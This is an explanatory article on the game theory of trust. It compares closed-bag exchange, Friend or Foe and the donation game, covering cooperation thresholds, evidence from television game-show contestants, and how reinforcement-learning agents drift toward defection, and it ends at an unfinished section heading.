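# Trust and cooperation between learning agents in Friend or Foe and closed-bag exchange games

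## The two games and what they test

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation devised it in 1950, and Albert W. Tucker supplied the story about prisoners that gave it its name. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have since used it as a simple model of trust. Closed-bag exchange and Friend or Foe are related games. In closed-bag exchange, two traders swap bags without seeing inside, and either may hand over an empty one. In Friend or Foe, which began as the last part of a television quiz, two players secretly choose whether to share a pot of money or try to take it all. Computer scientists have learning agents, which are programs that change their choices according to the payoffs they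 have received, play such games to find out whether two agents come to cooperate when each is rewarded only for its own winnings.

### Two bags in the forest

In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983) thought the story of the prisoners confused newcomers, so he told one about trade instead. A buyer with plenty of money wants something that only one dealer has, such as stamps or diamonds. They agree on terms that suit them both, but they have to trade in secret. Each will leave a bag at an agreed spot in the forest and pick up the other's bag somewhere else. They will never meet or have any further dealings.

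The buyer does better by leaving an empty bag, whatever the dealer does. If the dealer's bag is full, the buyer gets the goods for free, and if it is empty, the buyer at least keeps the money. If the dealer reasons the same way, both leave empty bags and the trade they both wanted doesn't happen.

Hofstadter put points on the four outcomes. The buyer's points come first in each cell:

| | Dealer leaves a full bag | Dealer leaves an empty bag |
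|---|---|---|
| **Buyer leaves a full bag** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Buyer leaves an empty bag** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the closed-bag exchange, each trader gets 2 points if both leave full bags and 0 if both leave empty ones, not counting the wasted trip. If only one leaves a full bag, that trader loses 1 point and the cheat gets 4. Hofstadter set the cheat's payoff that high to reflect the pleasure of getting something for nothing.

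Leaving a full bag counts as cooperating, or choosing the action that helps both players. Leaving an empty one counts as defecting, or taking advantage of the other player. A player's payoff is T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. In the forest, T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. A prisoner's dilemma must meet two conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, makes the buyer's argument valid. The second, (T + S)/2 < R, ensures that two players who take turns cheating each other do worse than two who always cooperate.

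Adding the same number to every payoff does not change the dilemma. In Hofstadter's version of the prisoners' story, two suspects get two years each if both keep silent and four each if both confess; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. Counting the years as negative points and adding 4 gives the payoffs in the bag table. Adding 1 to those gives 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his book on cooperation and that many later experimenters adopted. Experiments with these payoffs therefore test the same game as the closed-bag exchange.

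The only Nash equilibrium in the closed-bag game is for both players to hand over empty bags. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

### All of the pot or half of it

Friend or Foe went on air on the Game Show Network, an American cable channel, in June 2002. Pairs of strangers answered trivia questions to build up a pot, and each pair, on leaving the show, played one round for the money. Both players chose "friend" or "foe" at the same moment. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2004), in *Friend or Foe?*, write the payoffs in terms of a pot of size x. With a pot of 1 they are:

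| | Player 2: Friend | Player 2: Foe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Friend** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: Foe** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in Friend or Foe are therefore T = 1, R = ½, P = 0 and S = 0. With a pot of 4, they become T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = 0, which differ from the closed-bag payoffs only in S. In the closed-bag game, a buyer who leaves money and finds an empty bag is one point worse off than if they had left an empty bag too, so S = −1. In Friend or Foe, a contestant who chooses Friend against Foe gets nothing, but would also have got nothing by choosing Foe.

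### Greed and fear

A player can have two motives to defect. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. In the closed-bag exchange, greed is 2 and fear is 1. In Friend or Foe with a pot of 4, greed is also 2, but fear is 0.

The two games differ in how much defection is worth to someone who is unsure of the other player. In the closed-bag exchange, leaving an empty bag gains 2 points over leaving a full one if the dealer is honest and 1 point if the dealer cheats, so an empty bag is always better. In Friend or Foe, choosing Foe gains 2 points over choosing Friend if the other contestant chooses Friend, and nothing if the other chooses Foe. The more a contestant suspects the other of choosing Foe, the less they can expect to gain by choosing it themselves, and a contestant who is certain of meeting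 Foe scores the same with either choice.

In Friend or Foe, playing Foe is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than playing Friend and sometimes better. In the closed-bag exchange, handing over an empty bag is strictly dominant, meaning it is always better. Because Foe is only weakly dominant, Friend or Foe has more equilibria. Foe against Foe is a Nash equilibrium, but so is Friend against Foe, because the player who chose Friend would get nothing either way and the player who chose Foe already has the whole pot. A learning agent whose opponent always plays Foe earns nothing whichever action it chooses, so its payoffs don't favor either action.

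The two games also differ in how cheating affects the total payoff. In Friend or Foe, if only one contestant chooses Foe, that contestant receives the whole pot, and the money is lost only if both choose Foe. In the closed-bag exchange, cheating by one trader lowers the combined score from the 4 points of a fair swap to 3, and two empty bags lower it to 0.

Real contestants chose Friend about half the time, which the prize money cannot explain. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues account for it by adding two feelings to the table. Guilt lowers the payoff of a player who grabs from a Friend, and dismay lowers the payoff of a Friend who meets Foe. Friend is then the better choice when

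guilt − (odds that the other chooses Foe) × dismay > half the pot.

A player whose guilt exceeds half the pot is a conditional cooperator, who cooperates if they expect the other to cooperate and defects otherwise. With a pot of 1, a guilt of 0.7 and a dismay of 0.2, for example, the player chooses Friend as long as the other is more likely to choose Friend than Foe. Dismay pushes S below P, so people who feel it have some fear of choosing Friend when the other chooses Foe. The money alone doesn't create this fear, so a program rewarded only with money doesn't have it.

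### The donation game

Much of the research on cooperation uses a simpler model of exchange, the donation game. Each player decides whether to give the other something. A gift lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by v, with v larger than c. This makes T = v, R = v − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Greed and fear both equal c, because giving reduces a player's payoff by c whether or not the other player gives.

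The closed-bag exchange doesn't quite fit this model, even though its story is about giving and receiving. A sucker's payoff of −1 implies that the cost c is 1, and a temptation payoff of 4 implies that the value v is 4. Mutual cooperation should then give each player 3 points, but Hofstadter's table gives 2. In his table, handing over a full bag lowers a player's payoff by 2 points if the other bag is full, but by only 1 point if it is empty. The extra point is the pleasure of getting something for nothing, which a player loses by giving something in return.

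In a donation game T + S always equals R + P, which gives a quick test for any payoff table. For the bags these sums are 3 and 2. For Friend or Foe with a pot of 4 they are 4 and 2, a worse fit, because choosing Friend instead of Foe loses 2 against a Friend and nothing against a Foe. A donation game with v = 4 and c = 2 comes close to both, with T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. Greed (T − R) is 2 in all three games, while fear (P − S) is 0 in Friend or Foe, 1 in the bags and 2 in the donation game.

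### Playing again

So far each pair has met only once, in what is called a one-shot game. In a repeated game, the same pair plays many times. Hofstadter makes the forest trade a repeated game by supposing that the buyer and the dealer agree to swap bags every month for life. Neither knows the other's age, so neither knows when the arrangement will end, and whoever leaves an empty bag this month may get one in return next month.

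The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It can also be read as the chance that there is a next round. In that case, a pair can expect to play 1/(1 − δ) rounds in total, which is two rounds if δ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9.

The uncertain ending is important. Suppose, as Hofstadter does, that the buyer secretly learns that the dealer is about to die. A buyer who cares only about points will leave an empty bag, since the dealer won't be able to punish him. If both traders know which month is the last, both will cheat in that month. They then have no future trades to protect in the month before, so they will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first swap.

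This argument doesn't apply to Friend or Foe, at least in theory, because the game has additional equilibria. In a three-round game with a pot of 1 each round and a known end, the players can agree to share in round one, then let one player take the whole pot in round two and the other take it in round three. Each earns 1½. If either player chooses Foe in round one, the other chooses Foe in both remaining rounds, and the player who broke the agreement earns only 1. Neither player gains by breaking the agreement at any point. But the agreement requires a player to choose Friend while expecting Foe, with nothing to gain from doing so, which is a weak basis for trust.

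In Friend or Foe, a player who alternates between taking the pot and getting nothing averages ½ a round, the same as from sharing. The game therefore fails Hofstadter's condition (T + S)/2 < R, because the two sides are equal. The closed-bag exchange meets the condition, since two rounds of taking turns bring each trader 4 − 1 = 3 points, against 4 for two honest swaps. Counting Friend choices can therefore mislead as a measure of cooperation in repeated Friend or Foe. Players who take perfect turns and players who each toss a coin both choose Friend half the time, but the turn-takers waste nothing and average 0.5 a round, while the coin-tossers both choose Foe in a quarter of the rounds and average 0.375.

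The best-known rule for repeated play is tit for tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran and Hofstadter describes. For the first, game theorists sent in 14 programs, Axelrod added one that chose at random, and every program played every other for 200 rounds. Tit for tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest entry and won. Axelrod sent out a full analysis and invited new entries. This time 62 people or teams responded, and tit for tat won again, although everyone had known it was coming. It never outscored its partner in a match, but it had the highest total because it got so many different programs to cooperate with it. Only one of the top fifteen programs in the second tournament was ever the first to defect. Axelrod argued that a good rule is never the first to defect, retaliates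 quickly and then forgives. No rule is best against every player, because the best reply to one who ignores the other's moves is to defect every time.

The tournaments used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so they tested the closed-bag exchange game. In Friend or Foe, a player can exploit tit for tat by alternating between Foe and Friend, starting with Foe, and collecting the whole pot in every odd round. Because the first gain comes immediately, this earns more than steady sharing at any discount factor δ below 1. At δ = 0.9, the discounted average is about 0.53 per round, compared with 0.5 for sharing. In the closed-bag game, alternating no longer earns more than steady cooperation once δ reaches two thirds.

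### How much future is enough

A harsher rule than tit for tat is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. Economists call it grim trigger. Against someone who follows it, steady cooperation earns R in every round, or R/(1 − δ) in total. Defection earns T once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The retaliation threshold is the lowest discount factor at which permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation. It is (1 − ½)/(1 − 0) = ½ for Friend or Foe with a pot of 1, and (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = ½ for the closed-bag exchange. At a discount factor of ½, an honest trader expects 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 points, the same total as a thief, who gets 4 points at once and nothing afterward.

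The formula does not include S, so it does not account for fear. It assumes that the other player is certain to start by cooperating, so a cooperator never meets a defector. A trader going to the forest for the first time cannot be certain that the other trader will cooperate.

Suppose this trader thinks it equally likely that the dealer follows grim trigger or will always cheat. With δ at ½, following grim trigger oneself earns 4 points against an honest dealer and −1 against a cheat, an average of 1.5. Always leaving an empty bag earns 4 and 0, an average of 2. Cooperation could be sustained, and it is still the worse bet. If δ rises to 0.6, a lasting honest trade is worth 5 points, the average for grim trigger becomes (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and the two options are level. In general, cooperating is the safer bet when

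δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The numerator is greed plus fear. The ratio is 3/5 = 0.6 for the closed-bag exchange. For Friend or Foe it is ½, which is the same as the retaliation threshold.

This safer-bet criterion comes from *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011), which derives it from axioms about when players should be expected to cooperate, rather than from beliefs. Only one criterion satisfies all the axioms, which *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) summarizes. For instance, rescaling the payoffs changes nothing, and cooperation disappears if the sucker's payoff is bad enough. The axiom that most determines the formula gives greed and fear equal weight. Someone who finds that arbitrary may prefer the derivation from a 50:50 belief in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*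 (Andres, 2024). Blonski and colleagues describe their critical value as strictly larger than the standard one, which is true whenever P is above S. In Friend or Foe, P equals S, so the two values are the same.

Andres also gives a formula for any belief. If p is the probability that the dealer follows grim trigger rather than constant cheating, the threshold for δ in closed-bag exchange is (1 + p)/(1 + 3p). A trader who is 90% confident that the dealer follows grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.51, and one who is 25% confident needs 0.71. Suspicion alone can therefore stop trade, even between people who care a lot about the future. In repeated Friend or Foe, the threshold is ½ for every p above zero because a player loses nothing by trusting the wrong person, so only impatience can prevent cooperation.

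| | Friend or Foe, pot of 4 | Closed bags | Donation game, v = 4, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0, −1 | 4, 2, 0, −2 |
| Greed (T − R) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fear (P − S) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two rounds of taking turns (sharing pays 4) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Retaliation threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safer-bet threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

Experiments with people suggest that the safer-bet threshold matters most. Breitmoser re-analysed about 37,000 decisions by 748 people in four experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. First-round cooperation reached about half of all games almost exactly where δ crossed that threshold. On average, his subjects cooperated about 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 10% after mutual defection and 30% after only one player had defected, whichever player it was, so they were not playing tit for tat. Andres varied the sucker's payoff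 in the laboratory and let some pairs talk before they played. Talking raised cooperation, but the sucker's payoff still made a difference, so a promise seems to reduce fear without removing it. P was above S in all these experiments, so they are evidence about the closed-bag game, and the threshold of ½ for Friend or Foe is only a calculation.

### Learning agents and the two games

The thresholds apply to players who can work out what a strategy will earn, but a learning agent has to find out by playing. Many of the agents in this field use Q-learning, a rule that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In one-shot play there is only one situation, so the agent keeps two estimates, one for each action. In repeated play the situation might be what both players did last time. An independent learner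 treats the other player as part of its surroundings and does not model the other's learning. The alternative, opponent shaping, takes into account how an agent's own actions change what the other agent learns.

Four searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that trains an agent on Friend or Foe or closed-bag exchange under its own name. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such a study may exist. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from prisoner's dilemmas with other labels. Results from those with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 apply directly to closed-bag exchange. They apply to Friend or Foe only with some care, because these dilemmas all include fear, meaning that a player earns less by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too.

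Language models have played the television game without being trained on it. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the ending of the British show Golden Balls, where the choices are "split" and "steal" and the payoffs are the same as in Friend or Foe. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) had models play 15 rounds of Split or Steal, but with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are those of the bag exchange with one point added to each. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) uses Split or Steal only as a story in a test of emotional reasoning, and the model does not play the game.

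The language-model agents in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) promise each other trades and then decide how much to hand over, as in a closed-bag exchange where a bag can also be half full. The closest study to this exchange that trains its agents is *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which simulated agents learn to swap goods while keeping a safe distance from each other. But their goods lie in the open, and an agent can wait until its partner has put something down, which traders in a closed-bag exchange cannot do. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) includes a "Friend-or-Foe" game that shares only its name with the quiz show. It takes place on a grid where a weak player can end the game before the others reach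 their more valuable goals.

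## How people play Friend or Foe for money

Several hundred people have played Friend or Foe for real money, and their choices are a natural benchmark for artificial agents playing the same game.

Each episode brought together six strangers. Three of them chose partners from the other three after a producer described everyone's good and bad points. The pairs then sat in separate booths and answered trivia questions, most of them worth $500 or $1,000. After each round, the lowest-scoring pair played for its pot and left. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White, 2003) covers all 105 episodes, with 315 games and 630 players. The pots ranged from $200 to $16,400 and averaged about $3,300.

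About 55% of the players chose Foe and 45% chose Friend. The introductions to the 2003 paper and a 2004 draft give 55% as the share for Friend, but the tables in both show it is the share for Foe. *Coöperatie in spelshows*, a Dutch review of game show research by Van den Assem and van Dolder, also gives 45% as the share for Friend for the version published in 2010.

The size of the pot made almost no difference to how often players chose Friend. About 45% chose it both when the pot was under $3,000 and when it was over $5,000. The one exception was the minimum pot of $200, where 61% of 36 players chose Friend. Those pairs had answered no questions correctly, so something other than the small sum may explain why more of them chose Friend.

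In the model of guilt and dismay described earlier, a player chooses Friend only if the guilt of taking the whole pot outweighs half its value. If everyone's guilt were equivalent to losing a fixed $500, nobody would share a pot of more than $1,000. Since the Friend rate hardly changed as pots grew, guilt must have increased roughly in proportion to the pot. The median pot among players who chose Friend was about $2,700, so under this model half of them would have paid at least $1,350 to avoid the guilt of taking it all.

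Contestants also seem to have cared about who had earned the money. In the first season, the partner who had supplied fewer correct answers was more likely to choose Friend. Each extra correct answer raised a player's chance of choosing Foe by about 5 percentage points. This effect disappeared in the second season.

### What contestants could learn by watching

The producers taped the first 40 episodes before the show aired, so none of those contestants had ever seen the game played. They taped the other 65 in late summer 2002, when contestants could have watched the 120 games of the first season. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues could therefore look for signs that later contestants had learned from earlier games, even though each person played only once.

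In the first season, 65% of players aged 27 or under chose Foe, compared with 39% of older players. The opponent's age, sex, race and home region had no detectable effect on the choice. In *Friend or Foe? A Natural Experiment of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, List (2006) studied 117 games from the same season and also found that the partner's traits did not significantly affect the choice. In his sample, 50% of players chose Friend.

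In the second season the opponent began to matter. Women, white players and older players had chosen Friend somewhat more often than others in the first season, and these three groups now treated opponents like themselves differently from the rest:

| Player and opponent | Foe rate, season 1 | Foe rate, season 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women against women | 44% | 45% |
| Women against men | 48% | 66% |
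| White players against white players | 51% | 53% |
| White players against black players | 46% | 75% |
| Older players against older players | 40% | 55% |
| Older players against younger players | 38% | 62% |

Men and younger players showed no such change. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence of conditional cooperation. They argue that the broadcasts let conditional cooperators guess whether the other player would choose Friend or Foe.

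The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table. The rise in women's Foe rate against men is well supported, but the claim depends on the difference between that rise and the lack of one against women, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.07. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The corresponding p-values are 0.08 for race and 0.21 for age. A joint test of whether two women, two older players or two white players behave differently together gives stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.01.

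Of age, sex and race, only age clearly separated Friends from Foes in the first season. It was therefore the best clue a viewer could have picked up, yet second-season players distinguished least by age. The first-season gaps by sex and race were small enough to be chance, so contestants who treated men or black players as likely Foes may have been acting on beliefs they already held. The data do not record who had watched the show.

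List found that first-season players made a similar misjudgement when picking partners. Players aged 31 or over chose Friend 63% of the time, against 41% for younger ones, so each extra year of a partner's age was worth nearly $100 to a player planning to choose Foe. But contestants did not seek out older partners, and women and younger players tended to avoid them. Being chosen did seem to build some trust. Pairs formed when a player picked from several offers were 23 percentage points more likely to end in Friend against Friend than pairs formed without such a choice.

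### Why better information can waste the pot

If players want to match each other's choices, they can win less money when they know more about their opponents. Suppose half of all players are conditional cooperators, who choose Friend if they think the other player is at least as likely to choose Friend as Foe. The other half care only about money and always choose Foe. When nobody can tell the types apart, every conditional cooperator chooses Friend. A quarter of games then end in Friend against Friend, half in Friend against Foe and a quarter in Foe against Foe, so the show pays out three-quarters of the pots.

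If everyone can recognise the other player's type, a conditional cooperator who faces a money player switches to Foe, and the pot is lost. The Foe rate rises from 50% to 75%, and only the quarter of games played between two conditional cooperators still pay anything.

In general, if p is the probability of Foe when players have no information, the expected share of the pot paid out falls from 1 − p² to (1 − p)². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the share of games between a conditional cooperator and a money player, and it is largest at p = 0.5. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues describe the loss as growing with p, which is true of the loss as a proportion of what players would otherwise have won. The payout falls to a third of its former level at p = 0.5 and to a ninth at p = 0.8.

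Only the money players lose when players can recognize each other's type. In the example, a conditional cooperator averages a quarter of a pot with or without this information, because a cooperator who meets a money player gets nothing either way. A money player's average drops from half a pot to zero. Recognition therefore lets conditional cooperators punish people who would have grabbed the pot, even though the game is never repeated.

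On the real show, players had to guess from appearances, and the payout fell much less than it would have with perfect recognition. Contestants took home 79% of the money in the first season and 60% in the second. Perfect recognition would have cut the payout to 26% at the first season's Foe rate of 49%. Most of the actual fall came from players choosing Foe more often, 58% of the time in the second season. If they had chosen independently at that rate, both players would have chosen Foe in 34% of games, compared with the actual 36%. The share of games in which both players made the same choice rose from 49% to 57%, which could still be chance (p = 0.15).

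The losses fell on the groups that others had come to distrust. Women's average winnings stayed at about 35% of the pot, while men's winnings against women dropped from 44% to 17%. The winnings of Black contestants, nearly all of whom faced white opponents, fell from 52% to 13%. A player who judges opponents by visible traits punishes trustworthy and cheating members of a distrusted group equally.

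### Golden Balls

Contestants on Golden Balls, the British split-or-steal show, played the same game for much more money. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied 287 episodes broadcast between 2007 and 2009. Four contestants began each episode, and two rounds of voting reduced them to two. A largely random draw of balls with cash values then set the jackpot. The show is therefore a better test of how stakes affect cooperation than a quiz, where people who are good at trivia play for larger pots and may also differ in how willing they are to share.

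A Dutch show, *Deelt ie 't of deelt ie 't niet?* ("Will he share or not?"), used the same payoffs too. Van den Assem and van Dolder set the results side by side:

| Show | Games | Average pot | Players who chose to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or Foe, first season (List) | 117 | $3,705 | 50% |
| Friend or Foe, both seasons | 315 | about $3,300 | 45% |
| Deelt ie 't of deelt ie 't niet? | 69 | €2,977 | 43% |
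| Golden Balls | 287 | £13,416 | 53% |

On Golden Balls, players did split more often when the jackpot was small. When it was £500 or less, 73% split. The rate fell to about 45% for larger jackpots and stayed there, even when they were worth more than a year's pay. Van den Assem and colleagues call this "big peanuts" because a few hundred pounds looks trivial to someone who might have been playing for tens of thousands. In the earliest episodes, doubling the largest jackpot the draw could have produced raised the rate of splitting by about 12 percentage points. The effect faded as more episodes aired and contestants learned what a normal jackpot was.

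This may also explain why the American show had no such pattern. At the exchange rate of the time, £500 was about $875. Friend or Foe contestants playing for $500 or $700, which were more ordinary pots on their show, were not unusually generous.

### Promises before the choice

Golden Balls finalists had a short time to talk before choosing, and 53% of them explicitly promised to split. These promises predicted a player's choice better than anything else in the data. Players who made one were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who did not, after allowing for age, sex, the jackpot and other factors.

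Yet players who had received a promise were, if anything, 8 percentage points less likely to split, a result of borderline statistical significance. A believable promise reassures players who want to split if their opponent does, but it also lets players who are willing to steal expect to win the whole pot by doing so.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven studied the Dutch show and found, as van den Assem and colleagues report, that voluntary promises went with more cooperation but promises prompted by the host did not. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) reasoned that people who plan to steal still dislike lying outright, so they will prefer statements that they can later claim were true. A player who says "I will split" and then steals has lied outright, whereas "I'll split if you do" adds a condition and "you can trust me" only implies a choice. As they expected,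 players who used conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate.

Most people seem to use such clues poorly. In another experiment by Belot and colleagues, people watched clips of the Dutch show and estimated how likely each contestant was to share. Their estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who shared than for those who did not.

Van den Assem and colleagues found no sign of conditional cooperation based on expectations. An opponent's background characteristics had no joint effect on a player's choice, and no effect emerged as more episodes aired, unlike in Friend or Foe. This is stronger evidence than the Friend or Foe result because the study had 574 players and a clear set of promises, to which players showed no significant response. It does not rule out a wish to match what others do, since about half of subjects in other experiments cooperate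 more when they can see that someone else has cooperated. Golden Balls finalists also reacted to how their opponent had treated them. The 28 players whose opponent had earlier voted to remove them were about 21 percentage points less likely to split. Lies told earlier in the game, which were common and not aimed at anyone in particular, made no difference.

### Contestants, conversation and cameras

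The players had applied to appear on television, and the producers of Golden Balls selected applicants for "a good mix of characters", so they were not a random sample of the public. They met face to face, so looks and manner may have swayed them in ways no data set records. The name Friend or Foe may also have influenced players, as List points out, and so may the host's introduction, with its talk of sharing as friends or fighting as foes.

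The audience's effect is harder to allow for, because a contestant may choose Friend to avoid looking greedy on television, or Foe to avoid looking like a fool. Van den Assem and colleagues add that a player who expects the other to steal loses no money by splitting, and may as well look nice. That player would choose Friend without feeling any guilt about stealing, so the $1,350 estimate of the price of guilt is less reliable than it seems.

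A wish to look nice also changes the kind of game being played. Dismay pushes S below P, which makes the game an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Pride in having behaved well pushes S above P and turns the game into chicken, in which the best reply to a player who steals is to share. Based on the prize money alone, Friend or Foe is exactly on the border between the two, so small feelings in either direction can change what a player should do.

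List cites his own experiments with traders, who were generous in the laboratory but acted almost purely in their own interest in their usual market when they did not know anyone was watching. If being on television also makes people more generous, the sharing rates of 43% to 53% are higher than they would be for the same people in private, and are too high a standard for an agent that earns only points.

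## What learning does to cooperation in one-shot play

Unlike a contestant, a learning agent that earns only points is not swayed by guilt or an audience. In one-shot play, its choice has no effect on how others treat it later, so only the payoffs can change its behavior. Under the simplest learning rules, cooperation soon disappears in closed-bag exchange. It also declines in Friend or Foe, but more and more slowly, and one agent may keep choosing Friend indefinitely. The numbers below for these two games are original calculations from their payoffs, except where a study is named.

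### How payoffs push an agent toward defection

Cross learning is one of the earliest models of reinforcement learning. The agent has a probability of choosing each action. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it has just taken by

step size × payoff × (1 − current probability)

and lowers the probability of the other action by the same amount. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1.

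Suppose an agent with a step size of 0.1 plays Friend or Foe for a pot of 1 and is equally likely to choose either action. If its partner chooses Friend, choosing Friend earns the agent ½ and raises its probability of choosing Friend to 52.5%, while choosing Foe earns it 1 and raises its probability of choosing Foe to 55%. If its partner chooses Foe, the agent earns nothing either way and its probabilities stay the same. The agent drifts toward Foe without working out that Foe is the better choice, because Foe earns more against partners who choose Friend and only those games change its probabilities.

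Adding 1 to each bag payoff and dividing by 5 puts the payoffs between 0 and 1, with T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.2 and S = 0. With these payoffs, an agent also learns from meeting cheats. Leaving a cheat a full bag earns nothing, but leaving an empty one earns 0.2, which makes the agent slightly more likely to leave an empty bag again.

If x is the probability of cooperating, its average change per round is the step size multiplied by

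−x(1 − x) × (advantage of defecting).

The expression is the replicator equation, which biologists use for large populations. In that setting, x is the share of cooperators, and a choice spreads in proportion to its advantage. The factor x(1 − x) slows change when nearly everyone makes the same choice.

Börgers and Sarin proved the link between cross learning and the replicator equation in 1997, in a theorem that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) gives the two-player version, in which the learners' path converges to the equation's path as the step size shrinks to zero. With larger steps, chance affects the outcome more. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a cross-learning agent stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1, so an early run of rewards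 can leave an agent cooperating permanently.

### How fast cooperation declines

If payoffs are scaled so that T − S = 1 and x is the share of cooperators, the advantage of defecting is x/2 in Friend or Foe and (1 + x)/5 in closed-bag exchange. As cooperators become rare, this advantage approaches zero in Friend or Foe but never falls below 1/5 in closed-bag exchange, because only the bag game involves fear, meaning that a player who meets a defector does worse by cooperating than by defecting.

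Starting from 50% cooperation, the replicator equation gives these times:

| Cooperation falls to | Friend or Foe | Closed bags |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 9 |
| 1% | 205 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2,010 | 32 |

One time unit is 1/(step size) rounds, or 1,000 rounds at a step size of 0.001. At that step size, cooperation takes about 205,000 rounds to fall to 1% in Friend or Foe and 20,000 in closed-bag exchange. Each further tenfold fall takes about 11.5 time units (11,500 rounds) in closed-bag exchange, while in Friend or Foe each takes about ten times as long as the one before. Someone running a short Friend or Foe experiment could therefore mistake a slow decline for lasting cooperation.

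Under gradient learning, a more direct rule, the agent moves its probability of cooperating in whichever direction raises its expected payoff, at a speed equal to the size of the advantage. This removes the factor x(1 − x) from the equation. Cooperation in Friend or Foe then falls from 50% to 10% in about 3 time units and to 1% in about 8, but never quite reaches zero. In the closed-bag game it reaches zero after about 2 time units. Both declines are faster than under the previous rule, and cooperation still falls faster in the closed-bag game.

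### One agent can keep giving the pot away

These times assume that everyone cooperates at the same rate. Now suppose two separate agents learn Friend or Foe by playing each other, with probabilities x and y of choosing Friend. The replicator equation becomes

- change in x = −x(1 − x) × y/2
- change in y = −y(1 − y) × x/2.

Each agent's probability of choosing Foe therefore grows at the same proportional rate, xy/2, and the ratio (1 − x)/(1 − y) never changes.

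Suppose the agents start with probabilities of choosing Friend of x = 0.9 and y = 0.5. The ratio (1 − x)/(1 − y) is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and it stays constant as they learn, so x stops at 0.8 when y reaches 0. The second agent's probability of choosing Friend falls to 1% in about 11 time units. By then it takes the whole pot in about 80% of rounds. The first agent earns almost nothing, but it would earn almost nothing from Foe too, so its payoffs give it no reason to change. Gradient learners end at similar probabilities, about 0.75 and 0.

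Any gap between the agents' starting probabilities of choosing Friend has this effect, although a small gap leaves only a little cooperation. Agents that start at 0.51 and 0.50 finish at 0.02 and 0. In the first example, the agents end up choosing Friend 40% of the time on average, yet they never share a pot.

In closed-bag exchange, an agent facing a cheat still gains by leaving an empty bag. Its probability of cooperating falls from 90% to below 10% within 22 time units, whatever the other agent does.

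Game theorists have proved general versions of both results. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) credits Nachbar (1990) and Samuelson and Zhang (1992) with showing that the replicator equation and related models of imitation eliminate strictly dominated actions, such as leaving a full bag. Choosing Friend is only weakly dominated. In *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012) explain that such an action can survive if the opposing actions against which it does worse die out first. In their example, a monopolist can fight a new competitor or share the market. Fighting earns less than sharing only if the competitor enters, so if competitors stop entering soon enough, the monopolist may stay willing to fight. In Friend or Foe, choosing Foe earns more than choosing Friend only when the partner chooses Friend.

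The same paper states a theorem that, under the replicator equation, an outcome attracts all nearby play only if it is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by changing alone. In the closed-bag exchange, it is a strict equilibrium for both players to hand over empty bags. Friend or Foe has no strict equilibrium, because a player who meets Foe loses nothing by switching. An agent that stops at 0.8 could equally well have stopped at 0.7, and a small disturbance can permanently move it from one to the other.

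### What random exploration changes

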